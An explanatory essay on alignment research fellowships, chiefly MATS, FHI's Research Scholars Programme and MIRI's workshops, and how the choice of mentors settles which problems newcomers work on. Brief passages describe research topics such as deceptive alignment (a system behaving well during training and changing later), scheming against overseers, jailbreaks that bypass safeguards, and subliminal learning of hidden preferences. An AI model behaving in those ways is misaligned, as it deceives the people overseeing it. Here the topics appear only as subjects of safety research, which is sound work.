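# Mentor-led alignment fellowships and programs for originating research agendas

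## What the two kinds of program are

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including as the systems become very capable. Many people enter the field through a fellowship of about three months. Most of these are mentor-led fellowships, in which a senior researcher takes on a few newcomers and each works on a project in that researcher's area, much as an apprentice would. There have been far fewer agenda-originating programs, which ask participants to find and formulate their own research problems.

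Critics of mentor-led fellowships say these programs produce people who continue existing work and few who start anything new. Whether the critics are right depends largely on what counts as new. Looking closely at one research agenda helps clarify this.

### A research agenda and the people who work on it

A research agenda is a connected set of questions, methods and assumptions that can guide several projects over years. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set one out. People can train an AI system by judging its behavior, but some tasks are too complicated for a person to judge. The paper proposed a game in which two AI agents see the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent plays to win. If the question is where to go on holiday,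 one agent might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the final point in dispute, rather than weigh every consideration about every destination.

The proposal assumes that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues made this plausible with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation replaces the human. A judge who checks one proposed answer can handle problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. If two perfect players argue before the same judge for a polynomial number of turns, they can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP as well as problems like perfect play in turn-limited Go. The paper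 left mostly open the empirical question of whether people make good enough judges. In its one experiment, agents revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The paper ended with requests for future work.

Other people took up the requests. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models argue over questions about a short story that the judge could not read. Model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without help, and human judges 88 percent, compared with 60 percent. Work on the agenda continues. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives new rules for debate with worst-case guarantees. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human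 judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while weaker language models made no comparable gain in most settings.

An extender is a researcher who continues an agenda that someone else set. The term is not a judgment of quality, and the debate agenda shows why it shouldn't be. In 2018 that agenda consisted of an idea, a theorem and an experiment on handwritten digits. Extenders learned how well it works with language models and human judges, including where it seems to fail.

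A research lead chooses a team's problems and is responsible for its direction. The job requires research taste, which is skill in judging which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before seeing results. MATS Research, which runs the best-known mentor-led fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that taste is perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate and the most elusive.

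Ownership is the fellow's control over the question, the method, changes of direction and what happens to the project afterwards. It can be hard to tell who owns a project, and for the 2024 debate paper there are at least four defensible answers. According to the paper's note on contributions, Akbir Khan led the project. John Hughes and Dan Valentine, whom MATS funded for part of it, ran the experiments with language models and with human judges. Ethan Perez of Anthropic advised and supplied "a tremendous amount of experimental ideas". The question dated from 2018.

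### MATS, a mentor-led fellowship

MATS is short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, said the program had hosted 446 fellows in total in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. MATS planned its largest cohort to date for June through August 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

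Applicants first apply to one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who progress then apply to streams. A stream is the group of fellows working with one mentor or mentor team, and MATS organizes each one around a research agenda. MATS compares this second stage to applying to PhD supervisors. Some streams also require interviews, coding assessments or writing samples. Neel Nanda, whose stream studies the internals of models, asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research problem and present what they found. According to Kidd, roughly 7 percent of those who applied to streams in the most recent round were accepted.

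The main program is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research in Berkeley or London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who follows the project and helps when it gets stuck. Fellows usually submit a research plan around the midpoint and present their work at a symposium at the end. Selected fellows then enter the extension phase, which funds them for another 6 to 12 months. MATS has lately accepted about 80 percent of applicants to the extension, and by Kidd's figures about three quarters of all fellows go on to it, so for most fellows the fellowship lasts nine months or more.

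### Programs without a project waiting

In an agenda-originating program, the participant arrives without a project, and no mentor has one ready. The participant spends the early weeks learning about the alignment problem and the approaches people have already tried, then proposes questions, debates them with the others, abandons some, and with luck leaves with one that deserves several more months of work. Senior researchers teach and criticize but don't assign projects. Refine, an incubator that the company Conjecture hosted in 2022, roughly followed this format. AFFINE, a month-long seminar in 2026, went further. Its organizers gave thirty participants no projects and told them that nobody would judge them on output.

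The two kinds of program are the ends of a scale. A program's place on it depends on who picks the question, who picks the method, and who may change course once the work is under way. MATS's streams for summer 2026 varied in these respects. In one, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assigned the direction of the project but left fellows "significant tactical freedom", which let them choose much of the method. In another, on AI control (ways of using AI systems safely even if they are working against their users), the mentor proposed several projects by default, and fellows could pitch their own. In a third, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, planned to talk through the current state of his research with his fellows, hear what interested them, and settle on a topic by the second week. Demski also mentored at AFFINE, and his MATS stream looks closer to that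 seminar than to the cybersecurity stream, though his own research was still the starting point.

Fellows who can choose a question may also not be free to drop it later. MATS's "megastream" pools a large group of mentors. At its opening session, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitch projects, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they submit their preferences. Fellows can pitch projects too. From the second week each fellow has an assignment, and whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. On paper, at least, a fellow has a very wide choice in week one and much less say by week six. A fellow who is assigned a question but may drop it if it goes nowhere could well have more ownership.

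### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS has its own scheme for classifying researchers. The report *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues, describes three types, based on interviews that MATS staff held with 31 senior figures in AI safety in the winter and spring of 2024.

A Connector opens new lines of work by linking theory to experiment. Kidd's examples are Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, and Buck Shlegeris, whom Kidd associates with AI control. An Iterator advances existing lines of work through fast, well-chosen experiments. Kidd's examples are Perez, Nanda and Dan Hendrycks, though he says Hendrycks may cross some boundaries. An Amplifier makes teams more productive, typically by managing people or projects. Kidd's examples are technical program managers at the AI companies and research managers at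 MATS.

Among beginners, Connectors are roughly the people who set agendas and Iterators the people who extend them, but this doesn't hold for experienced researchers. The 2024 report, which acknowledges that few people fit one type purely, lists Nanda and Chris Olah as Iterators, yet Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd, credited both with having in a way defined their field. "Iterator" describes how a person arrives at the next problem, mostly by reacting to the last experiment, while "extender" describes whose agenda the problem belongs to. An Iterator with good taste can lead a team and can end up doing research far removed from any mentor's original work.

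The types matter for program design because they develop at different speeds. An Iterator with proven technical ability can do useful work fairly soon, given a problem and some support. Yams and colleagues think Connectors need to spend a lot of time arguing with other researchers and produce little along the way, so for them MATS should work "less as a bootcamp and more as a residency program". In the same report, they still advised MATS to favor Iterators in admissions, who were in demand among employers and are easier to identify and train.

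### Three separate questions

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which explained the reasoning behind Refine, argued that alignment needs far more conceptual approaches than it has, that the available mentorship is concentrated in a few existing directions, and that a different sort of program was the remedy. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, because different evidence bears on each.

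Whether mentor-led programs mostly produce extenders depends on what fellows do in later years. Kidd counts the MATS alumni Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, Paul Riechers of Simplex and, to some extent, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research as Connectors, and he guesses that there are dozens more. Three dozen would be 8 percent of 446 fellows, so most fellows could still be extenders. But a low share of Connectors would not show that mentoring was the cause, because MATS had reason to select for Iterators in the first place. By its own account, its results depend heavily on selection, since ten weeks is too short to build a researcher from scratch. The work fellows do during the program is also limited evidence. Some of the people MATS Research interviewed in 2025 said that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

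A program can avoid producing extenders and still produce no agendas. AFFINE's organizers argue that the mentor-mentee relationship discourages the "heroic agency" they want in people who will set research directions. This is a reason to expect the two kinds of program to differ, but confirming it would require following participants for years, and the organizers concede that they cannot measure the freedom of thought they were aiming for. The programs are also hard to compare because people who apply to one with no projects presumably already want to set their own direction.

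Producing extenders is a fault if the field lacks good agendas more than it lacks people to carry them out. Kidd would like to see more new ideas, but he thinks the central ones are still the best bets and would not advise a strong Iterator to drop them in search of a new paradigm. However, MATS Research, in a report for which Kidd gave direction, suggested that training people who set agendas may have higher expected value than adding people to existing agendas. By contrast, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organizer of a program built to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas" asked whether that had been the right target.

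## From workshops to mentor streams, 2015 to 2022

In 2015, newcomers to alignment research could join reading groups, attend a summer retreat or, in a few cases, do internships, but they had no mentor streams to apply to. By the end of 2022, MATS alone offered projects under seventeen named mentors. Newcomers lost some freedom in this change, though less than one might expect, because several of the early programs taught a single organization's research problems.

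### MIRI's reading groups and retreats

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In May 2014 it launched MIRIx, which paid mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers to organize workshops. MIRI (2014) let the organizers choose the content, which could be anything from friends reading MIRI's papers over snacks to several days of research on one approach. MIRI would sometimes send a researcher to give tutorials at the first meeting. Scott Garrabrant and a few others had wanted to run events like MIRI's official workshops and called them "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI asked for a name that did not imply it was in charge, and suggested MIRIx, by analogy with TEDx.

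MIRI hoped its local groups would get more people thinking about AI safety and help it find researchers to invite to its main workshops or hire. It listed fifteen groups, from Canberra to Zagreb, and had discontinued the program by 2024. Some of the listed contacts became important in the field, including Vanessa Kosoy, who was later a MATS mentor. But the groups' effect is hard to judge, because someone who starts a reading group on alignment would probably have stayed interested anyway.

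The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was more structured. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), MIRI expected a wave of interest after a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. It prepared for growth by scheduling six summer workshops and creating the fellows program with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer reasoning. The first program ran for three weeks in July 2015. The organizers admitted that it was a last-minute idea, which they would pursue only if they found at least 14 good participants. They said they could not have planned it a year earlier, before AI risk had become a respectable subject.

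MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes the second program, which 14 people attended for 16 days, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda. They then spent three of the 16 days working together on research topics, and another three on forecasting practice, conversations with MIRI researchers and plans for later work. The 2018 program had much the same emphasis on MIRI's own problems. colm (2018), in *AI Summer Fellows Program*, promised crash courses in reflection (how a system can reason about itself), logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted) and decision theory.

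By the fifth program, in August 2019, the organizers were also trying to teach people to find problems. Their call for applications, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, listed "generative research skill", including the ability to "locate a good question", among four aims. CFAR's *August Newsletter* reported that 31 people attended for 14 days and heard Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch talk about their research agendas. They also practiced letting their own tastes and confusions guide what they did, "some of the time". In two weeks they could try choosing a question, but not learn whether it was a good one.

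The clearest known result of these programs is hiring. According to MIRI, the 2015 program produced one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers, although MIRI described the program's main purpose as teaching. Three hires is a respectable number for a three-week program, but the researchers it is known to have produced all joined the organization whose problems it taught.

### AIRCS

In 2018 MIRI and CFAR began a second series of workshops, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). Each lasted four or five days in a former bed-and-breakfast on the California coast, and MIRI paid for everything, including flights. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes a mixture of CFAR-style reasoning exercises and discussion of AI risk, including different people's ideas of where the technical problems lay. Many participants came from groups whose style of thinking MIRI liked, such as functional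 programmers. They spent the days in talks, classes and long walks, and nobody assigned them a research problem.

AIRCS became MIRI's main way of finding staff. MIRI (2019) wrote that its hires and job trials typically came from the workshops, of which it held eight in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. CFAR (2019) put about a third of its staff time into the workshops. The last ones took place in early 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic.

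One person who spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping MIRI recruit at AIRCS later described the participant on whom these efforts had the most obvious effect. The participant seemed quite uninterested in working on AI safety when their conversations began, but had decided to do so by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning and joined OpenAI to work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful rather than safer), and was still there at the time of the account.

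The helper still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, and one case can't settle the matter. More generally, the staff of a short workshop may change the course of someone's career after a few conversations, without learning much about the person or seeing what happens next. A mentor who works with a fellow for three months at least has time to notice what the fellow cares about, though no mentor controls where a fellow later works.

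### The Research Scholars Programme

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, gave newcomers far more time. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that job applicants there often seemed too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The institute started the Research Scholars Programme in 2018 to remedy this, under Owen Cotton-Barratt. It advertised about six salaried two-year places with "lots of latitude for exploration". Nine of roughly 150 applicants began that October, and a second intake took ten of about 250.

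The scholars largely set their own priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* says applicants listed questions they were curious about and outlined two projects, with no obligation to pursue any of them. Most of their time as scholars was free for their own work. Those who wanted more structure could join one of four six-week cycles a year, each spent on a single project under a supervisor. In the second year, each scholar was to choose a larger project lasting three to six months. An adviser met each scholar every two weeks, and the scholars picked their own advisory boards. The institute discouraged people who preferred detailed management from applying. It also suggested that anyone with a clear long-term project might do better to start it immediately under experts in that field.

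This program came closer than any other early one to originating research agendas, though it was never only about alignment. Scholars worked on biological risks, moral philosophy, forecasting and government policy, and some did little research.

About 11 of the first 19 scholars described the experience in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*. Asked what they liked most, one answered "the near-total freedom". Another found the freedom much harder than expected, having written a master's thesis in mathematics with barely any supervision and assumed that two years at FHI would be similar. But the thesis supervisor had pointed out which theorem to prove, and a proof is either valid or it isn't. At FHI the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and had little experience or guidance to help judge whether a paper was good or when to change approach. A third sometimes wished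 for more senior people who could give guidance in a particular subject.

The mathematician's difficulty is serious for any program without mentors, because people acquire research taste partly by having someone tell them that a promising idea is bad. FHI provided an adviser and a board for this. The scholars who wrote in were self-selected, so their complaints may not be typical, but FHI had picked them from hundreds of applicants partly for their willingness to direct themselves.

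Ten scholars left the programme in autumn 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight. Ozzie Gooen had received $200,000 to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Chris van Merwijk was joining FHI's AI safety team, and Cassidy Nelson was continuing as acting co-lead of its biotechnology team. The others went on to further degrees, a postdoctoral post, policy analysis and, in one case, managing the programme. One of the eight was running a new organization, which is a fair result for people at the start of their careers, but we can't learn much about the format from so few people.

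The programme did not last long enough to produce better evidence. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and according to Sandberg, the institute eventually lost researchers as a result, especially junior ones. It closed on April 16, 2024.

### Internships and a summer with a mentor

An intern joins a group that already has projects and works under someone in it, so internships are the closest ancestor of the mentor stream. Both MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, took research interns. In July 2018 they brought their interns together for a weekend on open problems in AI safety. MIRI's *Research Workshops* names five participants from CHAI, among them Alex Turner, and seven from MIRI, among them Evan Hubinger. Four years later both were MATS mentors. (AI Safety Camp, in which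 small teams take on a project together, was another way in during these years.)

Hubinger was also the first author of the alignment research from this period that looks most like the start of an agenda. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which he wrote with van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant, is about the possibility that training an AI system to meet one objective produces a system that pursues another. A capable system with different goals might understand that training rewards good behavior, behave well during training, and stop later. Ryan Kidd still explained the danger this way in his 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, calling it "the old Evan Hubinger paradigm".

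FHI counted the paper among its research scholars' achievements, and van Merwijk was one of those scholars. But the paper can't be credited to any single program, because Mikulik was the contact for the MIRIx group in Oxford, Garrabrant had helped start MIRIx, and Hubinger had been with MIRI's interns the summer before. These connections suggest that loosely organized programs with overlapping membership helped people with similar interests find each other, a benefit that counting hires would not measure.

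FHI moved toward assigned mentors when it ran a shorter program. Its 2020 summer fellowship, held remotely because of the pandemic, took 27 people from about 300 applicants for six weeks. According to *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, each fellow had a mentor and a research project by default, although there were exceptions and many fellows also spent a good deal of time exploring. FHI had been willing to let scholars look for a question when it could pay them for two years, but a summer fellow who spent a month looking would have had only two weeks left to work.

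### The SERI MATS pilot

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford University group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, started MATS as a trial in the autumn of 2021. The program aimed to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. Hubinger, by then a research fellow at MIRI, was the only mentor.

The organizers explained the plan on December 5, 2021, six weeks into the trial, in a post partly preserved as Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. The first stage ended with a distillation, which restates difficult research so that more people can follow it. Hubinger listed existing work, mostly posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Each participant signed up for one, then explained it and expanded on it. The organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 distillations on the Alignment Forum and its parent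 site, LessWrong, between December 7 and 17. They invited readers to vote and comment. Hubinger would assess every post and decide who went on to the second stage, original research with a mentor.

About five people took part in this first research program. They were nominated from a course, and MATS did not take open applications until the following summer.

The two stages had participants understand existing work before developing new ideas. Writing a distillation is a sensible test of understanding, because someone who can't explain an existing argument is unlikely to improve on it, and the result is useful even if the writer goes no further. It is a weaker test of whether someone can find a problem, because Hubinger had chosen every item on the list and participants at this stage only chose among them.

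One participant remembers the pilot as more open-ended than later cohorts. In a comment on a later post, this person also called the pilot more "diversity-focused" and described the later cohorts as closer to apprenticeships. The participant had found the open-endedness helpful but did not know whether anyone had intended it, and had not decided whether the later change was good or bad. This is one person's memory, but it could well be accurate, since a mentor with about five people can let them explore different directions, and the program did not yet have much structure.

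MATS had adopted the apprenticeship model by its second iteration. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) announced in April that MATS would pair aspiring researchers with established ones in Berkeley over the summer. Applicants answered questions set by each mentor. The cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, from organizations including OpenAI, MIRI and the Alignment Research Center, and spent its first five weeks online, according to *Johannes Treutlein*, MATS's profile of one of the fellows. Treutlein worked under Hubinger and co-authored *Conditioning Predictive Models*, of which Hubinger was a lead author. He published a follow-up paper in 2023, started a doctorate at CHAI, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024.

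*SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists 17 mentors, up from one about a year earlier. Refine also opened in 2022.

### Why the mentor stream won

By the time SERI began its trial, AIRCS had held no workshop for well over a year and FHI could not hire, so mentor streams did not have to compete with the older formats. Oxford's freeze was unrelated to whether research scholars chose good problems. The pandemic also disrupted retreats more than weekly mentor meetings, which can take place by video. This is an inference, but FHI's remote fellowship in 2020 and the online weeks of MATS in 2022 are both consistent with it.

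More people were also able to mentor by 2022. In 2015 a program on alignment theory almost had to focus on MIRI's problems. By 2022 MATS could recruit mentors from several organizations, and some of them, including Hubinger, Turner and Kosoy, had been interns or local organizers a few years before. The older programs may have helped supply these mentors, and having more mentors made those programs less necessary.

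Senior researchers' time was still scarce, and MATS was organized around that limit. In the winter of 2022–23 it added support staff. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* describes them as supplementing the mentors and as people fellows could go to with problems they would not take to a mentor. Mentors remained the main attraction. In *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, 61 percent of fellows said that at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. A mentor who gives each fellow an hour a week spends ten or twelve hours on that fellow over the main program, and may get help with a project in return. Researchers who teach at a retreat give up whole days to people they may never work with again. This difference would explain why busy people agreed to mentor, though no organizer seems to have made the comparison in print.

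Selection is also easier when there is a specific project to select for. FHI had to judge whether someone would use two years of freedom well, and relied on a research statement, references, a trial task and an interview. A MATS mentor could ask applicants a hard question about the mentor's own subject and read their answers. MATS's advice to favor Iterators, partly because they are easier to identify, dates from 2024, so it can't explain a design in place two years earlier.

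Mentored projects also tend to produce work that fellows can show others. The pilot planned to publish its distillations within two months of starting. Scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) produced papers as well, though the institute noted that a significant amount of their work was not public. Fellows have reason to want publications. When the 2023 summer program ended, three quarters of the cohort still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. A fellow who gets a workable problem in the first week will probably publish sooner than one who spends that week looking for a problem, and this likely made mentor streams attractive to applicants.

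The idea that funders preferred mentor streams has the weakest evidence. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of the field, recommended $2,652,500 for MIRI, whose planned activities included the summer fellows program and the workshops for computer scientists. It had also granted FHI £13.3 million in 2018, much of which went unspent, by Sandberg's account, because the faculty limited FHI's hiring. Money was therefore available for open-ended training in those years. Funders may have become more selective later. In a debate about new AI safety organizations, one commenter argued that nonprofits in the field have no customers to correct them and so respond mainly to funders, AI companies and local prestige. An organizer who needed a grant renewed would have noticed that papers and job placements are easy to show to funders, companies and peers, whether or not any funder asked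 for a mentor-led design.

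## How choosing mentors settles which problems get worked on

By the end of 2022, MATS had built its program around a limited supply of senior researchers. The people who choose those researchers therefore largely determine what the fellows study. Fellows can still influence their research questions, but usually within a range that others set months earlier.

MATS describes its process as a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisors, the advisors help choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose a specific project. MATS uses this process because its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety and wanted guidance from experts. Fellows therefore choose last, from the options that the earlier choices have left.

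### Choosing the mentors

In summer 2022 MATS accepted every researcher who applied to mentor. For the winter 2026 program it accepted 27 percent, according to Ryan Kidd. Over roughly the same period the number of mentors grew from 7 to a planned 100 for summer 2026, so the rate fell because many more researchers applied, and the drop doesn't mean that MATS covers fewer subjects. But MATS now rejects most mentor applicants, so it needs some basis for preferring one line of research to another.

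The best-documented round is the one for winter 2024–25, for which 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS. They wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS had room for about 80. The mentors described their field, their experience and the projects they might supervise, so many projects existed in rough form before any fellow had a place.

Twelve advisors then rated the applicants from 1 to 10. MATS had listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from research nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most rated only people whose work they knew something about, and the median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or higher. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected its advisors still had biases. In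 some neglected areas, it looked especially closely at the specialists' ratings. Applicants who averaged below 5 presumably had little chance, though MATS did add one latecomer who was very prominent in the field.

The round came out as follows:

| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Fellows' places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
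| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |

"Agency" covers most of the theoretical work, including agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason), cooperation between AI systems, and ways for a system to learn human values. MATS accepted 40 percent of the applicants in this area, close to the overall rate of 44 percent. It accepted 61 percent in oversight and control, and only 29 percent in interpretability (the study of models' internals). These rates show no sign that the committee was biased against theory, but they don't account for how good the rejected applicants were or for theorists who never applied.

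The advisors' own fields are a little more concerning. Six of the 12 worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and six on interpretability, with some overlap, but only one worked on agent foundations. Since all but one of the applicants had at least three reviewers, a researcher proposing work in agent foundations would almost certainly have received most ratings from people outside that subfield. Still, advisors don't necessarily rate their own subject leniently, since interpretability had six advisors and the lowest acceptance rate.

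One reader of the post objected that totals like these don't let an outsider check the chain of trust, and asked for the advisors' names. MATS had promised its advisors anonymity, by analogy with peer review, but it later named ten of the 12, including Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris, who have all mentored at MATS. MATS disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves, which deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. It can't do much about people's tendency to think well of research that resembles their own, and in a small field it would be hard to find qualified advisors with no stake in the result.

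For summer 2025, MATS added five more advisors. 115 people applied to mentor, and a reader counted 55 mentors on the program's website, a little under half the number of applicants. That share later dropped to 27 percent.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Prospective fellows are less likely to be accepted than prospective mentors. By Kidd's figures, MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 percent of those who submitted a first-stage application, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage.

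Applicants still choose tracks first and streams second. For the winter 2027 program, MATS also requires empirical-track applicants to pass one or two standardized tests of research taste and technical skill before they can apply to streams. Each stream has its own application questions, and some applications may include a research proposal. After any interviews and work tests, mentors rank the people they would like to work with. Applicants can apply to any number of streams within a track, but MATS's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a final matching process combines both sides' rankings and gives each successful applicant a single offer.

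Under earlier rules, an applicant could receive several offers. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who could choose among 40 mentors, interviewed with 12 and received offers from five, which the applicant later learned was an unusual number. Even with five offers, the applicant was choosing among subjects that mentors had already defined.

The most detailed evidence on how well the process works is a set of 31 unsigned analyses covering five cohorts, dated May 2026 and published on a website separate from MATS's own. The analyses (MATS, 2026) are very likely MATS's own work, because they use application records and confidential-looking material such as mentors' evaluations of fellows, and they make recommendations for the next selection round. They also contain debugging notes and the word "Generated" beside the date, which suggests that software produced at least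 part of them. They are useful as an organization's check on itself, but they are not an outside evaluation.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Of these, 804 applied to streams, mentors ranked 189, and 126 received offers, or 5.7 percent of all applicants. This was the first cohort in which MATS fully centralized the early review. Two cohorts earlier, each stream reviewed its own applicants, according to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*

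Central review gives an advantage to people whose past work resembles the mentors'. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains the scoring on the empirical track, where a language model graded each application against a rubric. Research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. The system multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. If an applicant from a distant area earns 8 out of 10 for research skills, the multiplier reduces that to 4.8, which lowers their total by 1.6 points out of 10 before a mentor has read anything. This is a reasonable way to find people who can start work quickly, but it would also hold back a strong researcher who wanted to bring in ideas from another area.

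Scores on the research-taste test were only modestly related to which applicants mentors ranked. The test was optional for each stream, and MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 of roughly 600 empirical applicants took it. A randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked would outscore a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

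Most of the people who accepted places got a stream they had asked for. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* looks at the 108 people who accepted an offer in summer 2026. Forty joined their first choice, and 66 joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream lower on their list, and 18 joined one that wasn't on it, often because they hadn't submitted a list. (The analysis counts 1,059 applicants at the stream stage where its companion counts 804. It doesn't explain the difference, which leaves the figures for these 108 unaffected.)

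Applicants can only rank the streams on offer, so someone matched with their first choice may still have wanted to study something else entirely. The sample also leaves out people who declined their offers, and a poor match is one reason to decline. The figures do show that applicants' preferences among streams influence where they are placed, and that MATS doesn't simply send people wherever there is space.

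The selection process is less successful at predicting who will do well. Depending on the cohort, application materials accounted for 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later evaluations. Scores on a standardized coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings. MATS concludes that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy" and advises against trying too hard to perfect it. If so, MATS can be much more confident about which subjects a cohort will cover than about which applicants will be its best researchers.

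### What a stream leaves open

The autumn 2026 streams vary as much as the summer ones in what they let fellows decide. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a stream on scheming (AI systems deceiving their overseers in pursuit of other goals) set the high-level direction and expect every project to follow an agenda they have already published. A stream on physical defenses against engineered pathogens gives fellows a short list of projects to discuss. Another biosecurity mentor offers "wide latitude" and welcomes ideas they haven't thought of, as long as they agree the project is useful and viable.

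The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit working on a theory of how neural networks behave, falls somewhere in between. ARC says in MATS's *Summer 2026* that mentor and fellow will choose a project together, based on ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. Most of its fellows work on several projects, so a disappointing first project need not take up the whole program.

The fellow with wide latitude in biosecurity has much more ownership than the one studying scheming, but both work within themes that a mentor proposed and MATS approved. For people who want to start a new agenda, MATS announced a separate Residency in August 2026, with an Incubation track that excludes anyone seeking to extend an existing one. It is for experienced researchers, so it doesn't change what most newcomers can do in a first fellowship.

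### Who sets the topics elsewhere

When an AI company runs the fellowship, its priorities usually determine which problems fellows can work on. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The questions have to be empirical and fit the company's research priorities. More than 35 percent of past fellows have gone on to work at Anthropic full time, which gives the company another reason to have fellows practice on its own problems.

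Fellows have done valuable work within these limits. One developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, using only a handful of examples. Anthropic says this became a key component of the safeguards on its deployed models. Others studied what they called subliminal learning, in which a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, provided that both had started from the same base model. Few people would have predicted that result, so a company can set the area of research without knowing what fellows will find.

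The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is newer, and it is less clear who chooses the research questions. It runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. OpenAI (2026) announced it as a pilot to support "independent safety and alignment research", with priority areas that include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They receive credits to use the company's models but no access to its internal systems, which rules out some questions regardless of who chooses. The announcement doesn't specify whether fellows bring their own projects or take one from a mentor. "Independent" could mean either that fellows choose their questions or only that they aren't employees.

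The Pivotal Research Fellowship, a nine-week program in London, uses mentors from outside the organization, much as MATS does. Pivotal asks applicants to look through a list of mentors for research that excites them, and shortlisted candidates complete a mentor-specific task. It typically accepts around 3 percent of applicants. Pivotal tells applicants that a strong match with a particular mentor can matter more than their overall background. It also promises that fellows "retain ownership of their research", which probably refers mainly to what they produce, because the list of mentors has already narrowed the questions they can work on.

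Of these programs, Anthropic's most clearly guarantees that fellows will work on the host's priorities. MATS and Pivotal can offer a wider range of topics because their mentors come from many organizations, but applicants to both still start by looking for a mentor whose subject interests them. A fellow with an unusual question has to find a mentor willing to supervise work on it.

### Two mentors whom MATS did not renew

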